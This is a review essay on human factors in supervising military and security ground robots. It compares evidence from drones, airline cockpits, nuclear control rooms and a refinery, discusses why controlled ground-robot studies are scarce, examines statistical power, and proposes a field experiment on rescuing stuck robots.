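Newer drone research adds to the evidence that poor automation harms the operator as well as the mission. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, which used eye tracking and four levels of failure, links failures to worse performance, higher workload and lower trust. But drone research offers limited guidance for ground robots. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026) found only 959 publications on human factors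 among more than 97,000 on drones since 2000. Most research on drone pilots' skills came from the military, where teams operate large fixed-wing aircraft, so its results may not apply to one person with a small drone.

### Control rooms

Nuclear researchers can test real crews in conditions close to their job, using full-scale simulators that copy a plant's control room and connect it to a computer model of the reactor. Licensed operators deal with simulated faults there. The Halden research centre in Norway has long run such experiments. Researchers can also use SAGAT's approach by freezing the simulator. In one version made for control rooms, they hide the displays and ask operators whether particular readings have recently risen, fallen or stayed the same.

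Some of the evidence that SART partly measures workload also comes from ratings by licensed operators. The Cranfield ratings fit this, even though the participants were students and researchers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 nuclear experiment by Li and colleagues, among other work, as evidence that awareness and workload compete for the same attention when rare emergencies interrupt long periods of routine monitoring. Guards with patrol robots face the same pattern, but nobody appears to have tested them this way.

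In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They also believed that a valve had closed because a panel light showed that the system had sent the command to close it, but the valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. A robot operator could make the same error if a status line reads "moving to checkpoint" while the robot's tracks spin in mud. The display should show what the robot is doing, not only what the software has told it to do.

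Designers of small reactors want one crew, and possibly one operator, to run several reactors from a single control room, which raises a question much closer to fan-out. An undated article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes research on this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the researchers wrote it, the designs were unfinished and no commercial nuclear crew had shown that this could be done, so they looked at drones and visited two places where people already monitored several units, an oil refinery and a remote intensive care centre.

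At the refinery, one operator at a single console ran up to three process units, with about 250 controls and 2,000 indicators. Automation did most of the work. Engineers calculated how many tasks each operator could handle and moved some to a colleague if the load was too high. Each alarm had to give unique information and call for an action the operator could take. As a result, all nine processes combined produced only about two critical alarms per shift. Alarms from all of an operator's units appeared on one screen, so operators didn't have to search for them.

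The figure of three units per person leaves out much of the labour. Each process also had three to five people out in the plant who kept its equipment running, so four to six people looked after up to three units. Operators started and stopped the units by hand, and the refinery brought in extra staff for this and for serious faults. Ukrainian robot crews similarly depend on people who repair, load and deliver the robots, and a ratio that counts only the person at the screen leaves them out.

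In the intensive care centre, one experienced nurse monitored 30 patients in four hospitals. Patients were colour-coded by how closely they needed watching, with red for the most serious cases. Hospital staff gave any treatment needed, and when one case became critical, other nurses took over the rest of the list. The researchers saw a weakness in the displays, which made it hard for nurses to view the vital signs of many patients at once. One nurse can cover 30 patients because the nurse only watches and advises, so the ratio is little guide to how many robots a person could supervise while also having to drive one out of a ditch.

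Findings from the visits conflicted on whether the units should be alike. Refinery operators found that the differences between their units helped them tell the units apart. Nurses found that different record formats at each hospital slowed them down, and drone operators also had more difficulty with mixed groups. The refinery operators may have benefited because they worked with the same three units every day. A robot crew that receives a new model every few weeks is in a situation more like the nurses'.

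### Which results hold for ground robots

Some of these findings have a close match in the ground robot experiments, while others have none.

| Finding | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a drone's surroundings is harder than watching a car's | 18 people at Cranfield | One direct test, with more hazard positions in the air |
| People see a wrong mode label and fail to notice that it is wrong | One success in 32 cases | Apparently never tested |
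| People miss changes that call for a new plan | Pilots noticed about 30% | Partly repeated: people with a miss-prone RoboLeader agent completed about 60% to 76% of route changes |
| Consent gives better awareness than exception | One of three drone experiments | Apparently never tested head to head |
| Unreliable automation raises workload and harms performance | Drone operators | Repeated for workload and route changes, but not for the search for insurgents |
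| Crews do better when each person has their own vehicles | Drone crews | Not repeated: pairs sharing 24 robots found as many victims and reported less workload |
| Tests of spatial ability and attention predict performance | Norwegian police drone pilots | Repeated for spatial ability; attention mattered only in some conditions |
| Few, useful alarms let one person run several units | One refinery | Apparently never tested with robots |
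| Ratings of demand overlap with ratings of workload | Licensed control room operators | Repeated with a simulated car |

The RoboLeader operators probably noticed more changes than the pilots because changing routes was one of their main tasks, and an icon on the map marked every event. The pilots had to work out for themselves that the weather or traffic had made the plan a bad one. Soldiers in the field would often be in the pilots' position, because their maps would not show, for example, that a passing tank had weakened a bridge.

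The findings on shared vehicles may conflict because some partners divided the work better than others. The nuclear researchers mention a theory that drone operators who shared vehicles each assumed the other was looking after a particular one, so nobody did. They also suggest that the crews may not have worked well as teams. In the experiment with 24 robots, partners talked roughly three times as much when they shared the robots, which could have prevented such lapses. A unit that lets two soldiers share robots would have to make sure that they talk to each other.

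The most serious gap is the lack of research on mode errors. The US Army's plans for a cheaper robotic combat vehicle include several modes, including one in which the robot keeps watch. A stationary robot might be keeping watch, waiting for approval, stuck, or cut off by a lost radio link, and the video would look the same in all four cases. An operator who mistakes a stuck robot for one on watch may believe the flank is guarded.

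The closest experiments with ground robots did not plant a false mode. In Chadwick's study, people had difficulty noticing that a robot was doing the wrong thing for the situation, and in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, they missed icons that moved on a map. Researchers could copy the airline method cheaply by switching a simulated robot from consent to exception without warning, then recording whether the operator looked at the label, could say what it meant, and switched the robot back. Mumaw and Billman recommend judging by the last of these, because a correct action is the best evidence that a person saw the change and understood it.

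### Time, terrain and training

Airline pilots often have more time to respond than ground robot operators do. A pilot who looks at a new mode label 15 seconds late has usually lost nothing, but a robot moving at 20 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, enough to reach a ditch that was not on the screen when the operator looked away. A 30-second veto period like the one in the drone experiment would be of no use at that speed unless the robot stopped to wait. The robot would otherwise travel 167 metres before the time ran out, well beyond the 65-metre-long area that the off-road vehicle mapped in the Chinese experiment.

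Unlike an aircraft, a ground robot can stop. In a warehouse or on a quiet supply road, a robot that halts when it is unsure gives its operator all the time they need, so designers can use management by consent where a pilot would need management by exception. Near the front line in Ukraine, a stopped robot is an easy target for drones. The better method there may change along a single route, with consent up to the last covered position and exception beyond it.

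The pace of events differs even more. On the simulated fence patrol, the operator faced about 100 events an hour. Each flight from Amsterdam to London had about 35 mode changes, and the refinery had about two critical alarms per shift for all nine operators. The fence patrol tests how people perform when they have too much to do, whereas control room operators are closer to having too little.

Guards are likely to have the second problem, and research from other fields may be most useful to them. Mumaw and Billman cite evidence that performance can fall after only 15 minutes of watching for something rare. Pilots also let their minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, although they can sometimes stop themselves when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. Unlike a pilot who knows when the descent is coming, a guard does not know when an intruder will arrive. Operators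 of Israel's Guardium robot watched their screens for six hours at a time.

Terrain is harder to allow for because it changes how the automation fails. Autopilots and refinery controls handle the routine part of the job reliably enough for people to plan around them. A robot's driving software fails at fallen trees, deep mud and similar obstacles, often at the worst moment for the operator. The refinery added people for difficult moments. For robots, this could mean a small pool of spare drivers, one of whom takes over a stuck robot while the supervisor keeps watching the others. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2010 that future armies might need something like a call centre for their unmanned vehicles, and the nuclear researchers suggest handing a faulty reactor to a specialised team. The experiments on ground robots have mostly left one operator to both watch the robots and take over any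 that get stuck.

The need for extra staff also explains why a refinery operator has only three units. A refinery has to be able to cope when several things go wrong at once, so its engineers limit each person's load and keep others available. If a unit ran for four hours and then needed ten minutes of attention, one person could run 25 units according to the fan-out formula. An army that used average neglect times to choose the number of robots per soldier would have no margin for simultaneous problems.

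Training changes these problems but does not remove them. The 747 pilots flew no other type of aircraft but still overlooked modes that would have kept them from descending. In one of the eye-tracking studies Sarter reviews, 30 pilots and 28 people who had never flown searched a cockpit panel for faults. The pilots needed less time at each instrument and looked more often at the ones that mattered. Trained robot crews should likewise search video better than the students who took part in most of the Army's experiments, but the airline results give no reason to expect they would be much better at noticing an unfamiliar failure in their own automation.

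Soldiers also get far less practice than pilots. The drivers at Fort Bliss had half a day with their robot, and some Ukrainian operators go to the front after a few days. A pilot has learned what the aircraft normally does in each mode and can notice when it does something else. Soldiers at Fort Carson often could not tell why their robot had stopped, so any new fault looked much like the last one. For crews like these, a plain message saying why the robot has stopped and what it will do next may help more than another week of driver training, and this would be easy to test.

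## Why controlled studies of ground robots are fewer

Reviewers who sort research on robot operators by vehicle have found two to four times as many studies of drones as of ground robots, with the widest gap in military research. The true gap may be smaller, because the counts leave out many army reports and because every experiment with real vehicles in one review involved ground robots.

### What the counts include

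*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) lists 29 experiments selected for Canada's defence research agency. *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers 38 studies selected from a search of ten years of research on military robots and people.

| Studies | Drones | Ground robots | Both | Other or unspecified |
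|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bray-Miners and colleagues, all 29 experiments | 12 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| The 20 military experiments among them | 11 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The 5 experiments among them with real vehicles | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, all 38 studies | 22 | 5 | not given | 11 |

In the Canadian list, 18 experiments included a drone and 13 included a ground robot. That gap is modest, but it is large among the military experiments. The ground robot experiments were no smaller than the others, with a median of 15 participants. None of the experiments on drones alone used a real aircraft.

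The list also omits many studies. Bray-Miners and colleagues kept 46 of the roughly 80 articles they considered, and they call this small number their main limitation. They searched databases of government reports as well as journals, but their references do not include eight US Army ground robot experiments published by the end of 2011: three with tank gunners, three with RoboLeader, the reconnaissance simulation and the drive at Fort Bliss. Those eight would raise the ground robot count from 7 to 15, more than the 12 for drones. A wider search would also find more drone experiments, so nobody can work out the true ratio from this list.

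The Cranfield count probably misses most laboratory reports, because Lee and colleagues searched only Scopus, a database of published research, and included only papers in English. They also counted engineering papers. One of their five ground robot studies describes software for driving in unknown surroundings, which its developers tested in simulation. Their table includes one study of a vessel at sea, although they write in the text that they found none that involved people.

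Newer reviews show that researchers seldom treat ground robots as a separate subject. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, sorted 2,860 journal articles by field. Driving had 600, health care 572 and aviation 428. Ground robots had no category, and a study of their operators could fall under "military" or "system autonomy". There is enough drone research, however, for reviews of narrow topics. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* and *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load* (2025) each cover a different way of measuring drone operators' mental load.

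Drones may be unusual in how much they have been studied, rather than ground robots in how little. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar shortage of research on people who operate unmanned boats, compared with drones and self-driving cars. Its evidence comes from interviews with nine people at five companies and from watching engineers at work.

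The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum, however, that earlier research on how workload rises with the number of robots had focused on ground vehicles. The experiments on fan-out and victim search are consistent with her account.

Experiments that put trained operators in charge of full-size robots on rough ground are much rarer. Research on civilian robots has the same shortage. Wilk-Jakubowski, Kaczmarski and Wilk-Jakubowski (2026), in *Robots in Crisis and Disaster Management*, reviewed 76 publications and found that researchers had tested many of the systems only in simulations, prototype demonstrations or short experiments.

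### Aircraft flew themselves first

Researchers could study the supervision of drones earlier because drones could follow a route before ground robots could. In their history of unmanned vehicles, Bray-Miners and colleagues describe a Canadian drone that flew a programmed course and took photographs in 1964. A US ground vehicle programme in the early 1980s began with an eight-wheeled vehicle that reached about 3 km/h.

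This reason is the best documented, because Porat and colleagues describe how it shaped their own work. They wanted to increase the number of ground robots one person could control, but each ground robot still needed several operators at the time. They therefore tested whether one person could run a single robot, while their drone studies tested how many aircraft one person could supervise.

Low autonomy does less to explain why there are fewer simulator studies, because a simulated robot can drive as well as the programmer likes. By 2004 it was also less of an obstacle to field research. In the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reports 600 kilometres of test runs. The vehicles drove themselves for 93% of the distance at one site and 96% in an urban area, and operators stepped in for one to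 three minutes at a time. Researchers could have studied supervision with robots like these, at least on those courses.

### Regulators, licences and simulators

In the United States, only licensed operators may work the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor, and they must keep passing tests, partly on a simulator. Airline pilots need a licence, a qualification for their type of aircraft, and regular checks, usually in simulators. They can also report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976.

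These rules also help researchers by providing people with known training, expensive simulators that are already built, and records that show which errors are worth studying. Regulators also pay for research. ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that studies drones for the Federal Aviation Administration, examined what skills one person needs to supervise several drones in US airspace. Soldiers who drive ground robots need no such licence, and no public system seems to record their mistakes.

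This lack of regulation may have reduced the number of ground robot studies, but that is an inference. It does not explain the gap in the Canadian list well, because 11 of the list's 12 drone experiments were military and civil regulators have little authority over military drones.

Demand from armed forces probably mattered more. Porat and colleagues quote a US Defense Department plan for drones from 2005 to 2030 that called for research into when one pilot could control several aircraft at once. According to Bray-Miners and colleagues, Congress set targets in 2000 for a third of Army aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. By 2010 the US military had 7,494 unmanned aircraft and an urgent need for people to fly them. The Army never put its planned robotic combat vehicles into service, so it had no comparable need for crews.

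### Few operators, rough ground and fragile prototypes

Trained operators of ground robots were scarce when most of the experiments took place. But that does not fully explain the small groups in the fence patrol study, because the same team's drone studies also used only five to ten experts each.

Researchers may also be unsure whom to recruit. *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* (2022) reviews the traits that experimenters have considered, such as relevant experience and spatial ability, and concludes that it is still unclear which traits a supervisor of several vehicles should have. Ukraine now has crews running thousands of robot missions a month, but they have little time for experiments.

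Terrain may be another obstacle. Speakers at the National Research Council workshop said that ground robots need more detailed images than drones because the scene on the ground changes more and is less certain. It is a plausible inference that this also discourages experiments, because conditions can change between participants. Rain can turn a dry track to mud, and each passing robot deepens the ruts.

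Researchers have found ways round this, such as using scale models. In a 2005 experiment that Bray-Miners and colleagues describe, Chadwick had 61 people steer miniature robots through the same one-twelfth-scale model town, with fixed overhead cameras simulating a drone's view. People found more targets with one robot than with two, and the overhead view made no significant difference. A laboratory model cannot show how people cope with mud, but it allowed a much larger sample than any of the field trials.

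In 2007, Haas and Stachowiak moved the operators instead. Twelve people sat in a Humvee and searched for simulated targets while the vehicle was parked, driving on gravel or crossing rough country. They responded most slowly on rough country, and neither sound nor vibration was the best cue in every condition. Only three people were in their thirties and three in their forties, so the reported differences between age groups mean little.

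Faults in live trials are well documented, for example at Fort Carson and in the Wingman project. A breakdown during an experiment loses data, and a repair or software update means that later participants use an altered robot. No source measures how many experiments researchers abandoned or never started because of such faults.

### Cancelled programmes and restricted reports

The US Army has cancelled two large programmes that included ground robots, but it is unclear how much research this stopped. The RoboLeader experiments continued for years after the end of Future Combat Systems, the programme behind the tank gunner experiments. Cancellations probably harm field research, which needs the vehicles and trained crews, more than simulator research, which needs only software and volunteers.

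Some results are also not public. One of the databases that Bray-Miners and colleagues searched listed only unclassified US defence documents with no limit on distribution, so their count would miss restricted reports. Nobody outside the armed forces can say how many of these reports exist, or whether they cover ground robots more often than drones.

### Whether a simulator can stand in for real robots

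Simulators avoid most of these obstacles, so it matters whether people behave the same way in them as they do with real robots. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 people at Oakland University in Michigan, with support from the US Army's ground vehicle research centre.

Each participant guarded two computer servers in separate campus buildings. A small robot patrolled each server room and sent an alert to the participant's phone when it detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over the server. Participants could stop a hacker by coming within a metre. They also had to vent the servers to keep them from overheating. They could do this from a monitoring room that showed the robots' video, unless a server had passed 80°C.

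Half of the participants did this on foot in the real buildings. The others did it on a screen, in a virtual copy where each person's character walked at that person's measured speed. Everyone did three 15-minute runs. The study may be the closest anyone has come to a controlled experiment on guards with patrol robots, although the participants worked on the site and never drove a robot.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they protected the servers, in trust or in situation awareness (measured with SAGAT). Workload was higher with real robots in the last run (70 against 58 out of 100), but not significantly higher across all three runs. The kind of workload differed more clearly, with people in the real buildings reporting more physical demand and people at the screen more mental demand.

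The two groups also worked differently. In the real buildings, most people stayed in the monitoring room and left only when they had to, and one described the robots as "glorified security cameras". People who worked on a screen more often patrolled between the rooms and described the robots as assistants. Some complained that their character walked far too slowly, although it matched their own walking pace.

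Dallas and colleagues conclude that a simulation is a good stand-in for measuring performance and general human factors, but their experiment is too small to support this firmly. With 14 people in each group, it would miss a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) about half the time, and smaller differences more often. The screen group protected the servers better by 0.37 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations worse to 1.1 better.

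Better situation awareness was associated with better performance at the screen but not in the real buildings. Dallas and colleagues think the patrolling strategy made people depend more on predicting where trouble would start. They did not test whether the two relationships differed, and a sample of 14 people is too small to estimate either one well.

Earlier comparisons of virtual and real settings that they cite also disagree. Horsch and colleagues found no significant difference in awareness when a search-and-rescue task was identical in both settings. Sakib and colleagues found that a drone task caused more mental workload in virtual reality than outdoors. Adami and colleagues found that people who trained in virtual reality to operate remote-controlled construction robots became more aware than those who trained with the real machine. The virtual training could include failures that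 would have been dangerous to stage.

In the military experiments, findings about the limits of human attention and perception seem to carry over from simulation to the field better than findings that depend on how well the machine works. Operators had trouble with ditches in the simulated fence patrol, and soldiers had similar trouble with holes at Fort Carson. But automatic driving improved awareness in the Army's reconnaissance simulation, where the robot never got stuck, and not on the desert track at Fort Bliss. The Wingman crews' aiming function also worked in the simulator but not on the vehicle. Simulators can therefore mislead researchers most about the benefits of automation, unless researchers program the simulated robot to fail as often and in the same ways as the real one.

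### Why three to six people are too few

Researchers commonly call a difference of half a standard deviation moderate. If operators take an average of 60 seconds to free a stuck robot, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a moderate improvement would save 10 seconds, which could matter a lot under fire.

When each person tries only one of two methods, a simple formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

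people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)².

For a moderate difference, this is 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64 people in each group, or 128 in all. The formula assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Smaller groups have much less chance of success:

| People in each group | Chance of detecting a moderate difference | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
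|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 2.27 standard deviations (45 seconds) |
| 6 | 12% | 1.29 standard deviations (26 seconds) |
| 14 | 25% | 0.78 standard deviations (16 seconds) |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 standard deviations (7 seconds) |

With three people in each group, the chance of detecting the 10-second saving is barely higher than the 5% chance of a false alarm. The result would be significant only if the groups differed by at least 45 seconds, which would overstate the true saving more than fourfold. Groups this small can detect only very large effects, such as the threefold difference in the time to identify hazards on the fence patrol.

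A study needs fewer participants if everyone tries both methods, because each person is then compared with themselves. If people who are quick with one method tend to be fairly quick with the other (a correlation of about 0.5), 34 participants are enough to detect a moderate difference. A study with six would still have only about a one in six chance of detecting it.

Small samples remain a problem in current research. *When robots reshape teams* compares search-and-rescue teams with and without a robot. Teams found an average of 4.7 victims without the robot and 4.2 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging from the statistics, about 22 teams worked under both conditions. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 90 teams, so the result does not rule out that the robot made a difference.

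Some older experiments also spread a few people over too many conditions. Bray-Miners and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Sterling and Perala in which 12 people planned reconnaissance for several kinds of military unit with four combinations of drones, ground robots and sensors. The researchers compared the workload with that of driving to work. The sample was too small for statistical analysis.

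### An experiment that would help

Most researchers who compared ways of controlling a robot, including Andersson and Othman, did not measure how well operators rescue a stuck robot. An experiment that measured this would be useful.

Forty soldiers from one unit could take the same two-day course and then each complete two runs with a real robot on a one-kilometre track. In one run, the soldier would teleoperate the robot the whole way. In the other, the robot would drive itself and stop at three obstacles (a ditch, a log and a narrow gap), where the soldier would have to take over. Half the soldiers would start with each method. The obstacles would be in different places on the second run so nobody could steer from memory.

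If the automatic driving changed or broke down during the experiment, it would spoil the comparison, so a hidden engineer could drive the robot in the "automatic" runs and stop it at the same points every time. The soldiers would learn this afterwards. Researchers would work only on dry days, fill in the ruts between runs, and repeat any run that a technical fault interrupted.

The main measure would be the time from reaching each obstacle to getting past it. The researchers would also count collisions, rollovers, and how many of 20 target silhouettes the soldier spotted along the track. They would halt each run once to ask SAGAT questions, and give the soldiers NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire afterwards. Choosing the main measure beforehand would stop the researchers from picking whichever result happened to look significant.

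The sample of 40 soldiers allows for losses like those in the study by Dallas and colleagues, who recruited 33 people and had to drop five, three of them because of technical problems. At the same rate, 34 soldiers would remain, enough to detect a moderate difference between the two methods. The 80 runs would take about 40 hours if each needed half an hour, including resetting the track. One robot could do that in a working week, with a second identical one as a spare.

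The same soldiers could also do both runs in a simulated copy of the track, with the order of real and simulated runs balanced. This would show whether automatic driving has the same effect in the simulator as on the real track, but it would need more people. If automatic driving made a moderate difference on the real track and none in the simulator, detecting the mismatch would take about 65 participants. Two bases with 40 soldiers each would provide enough.
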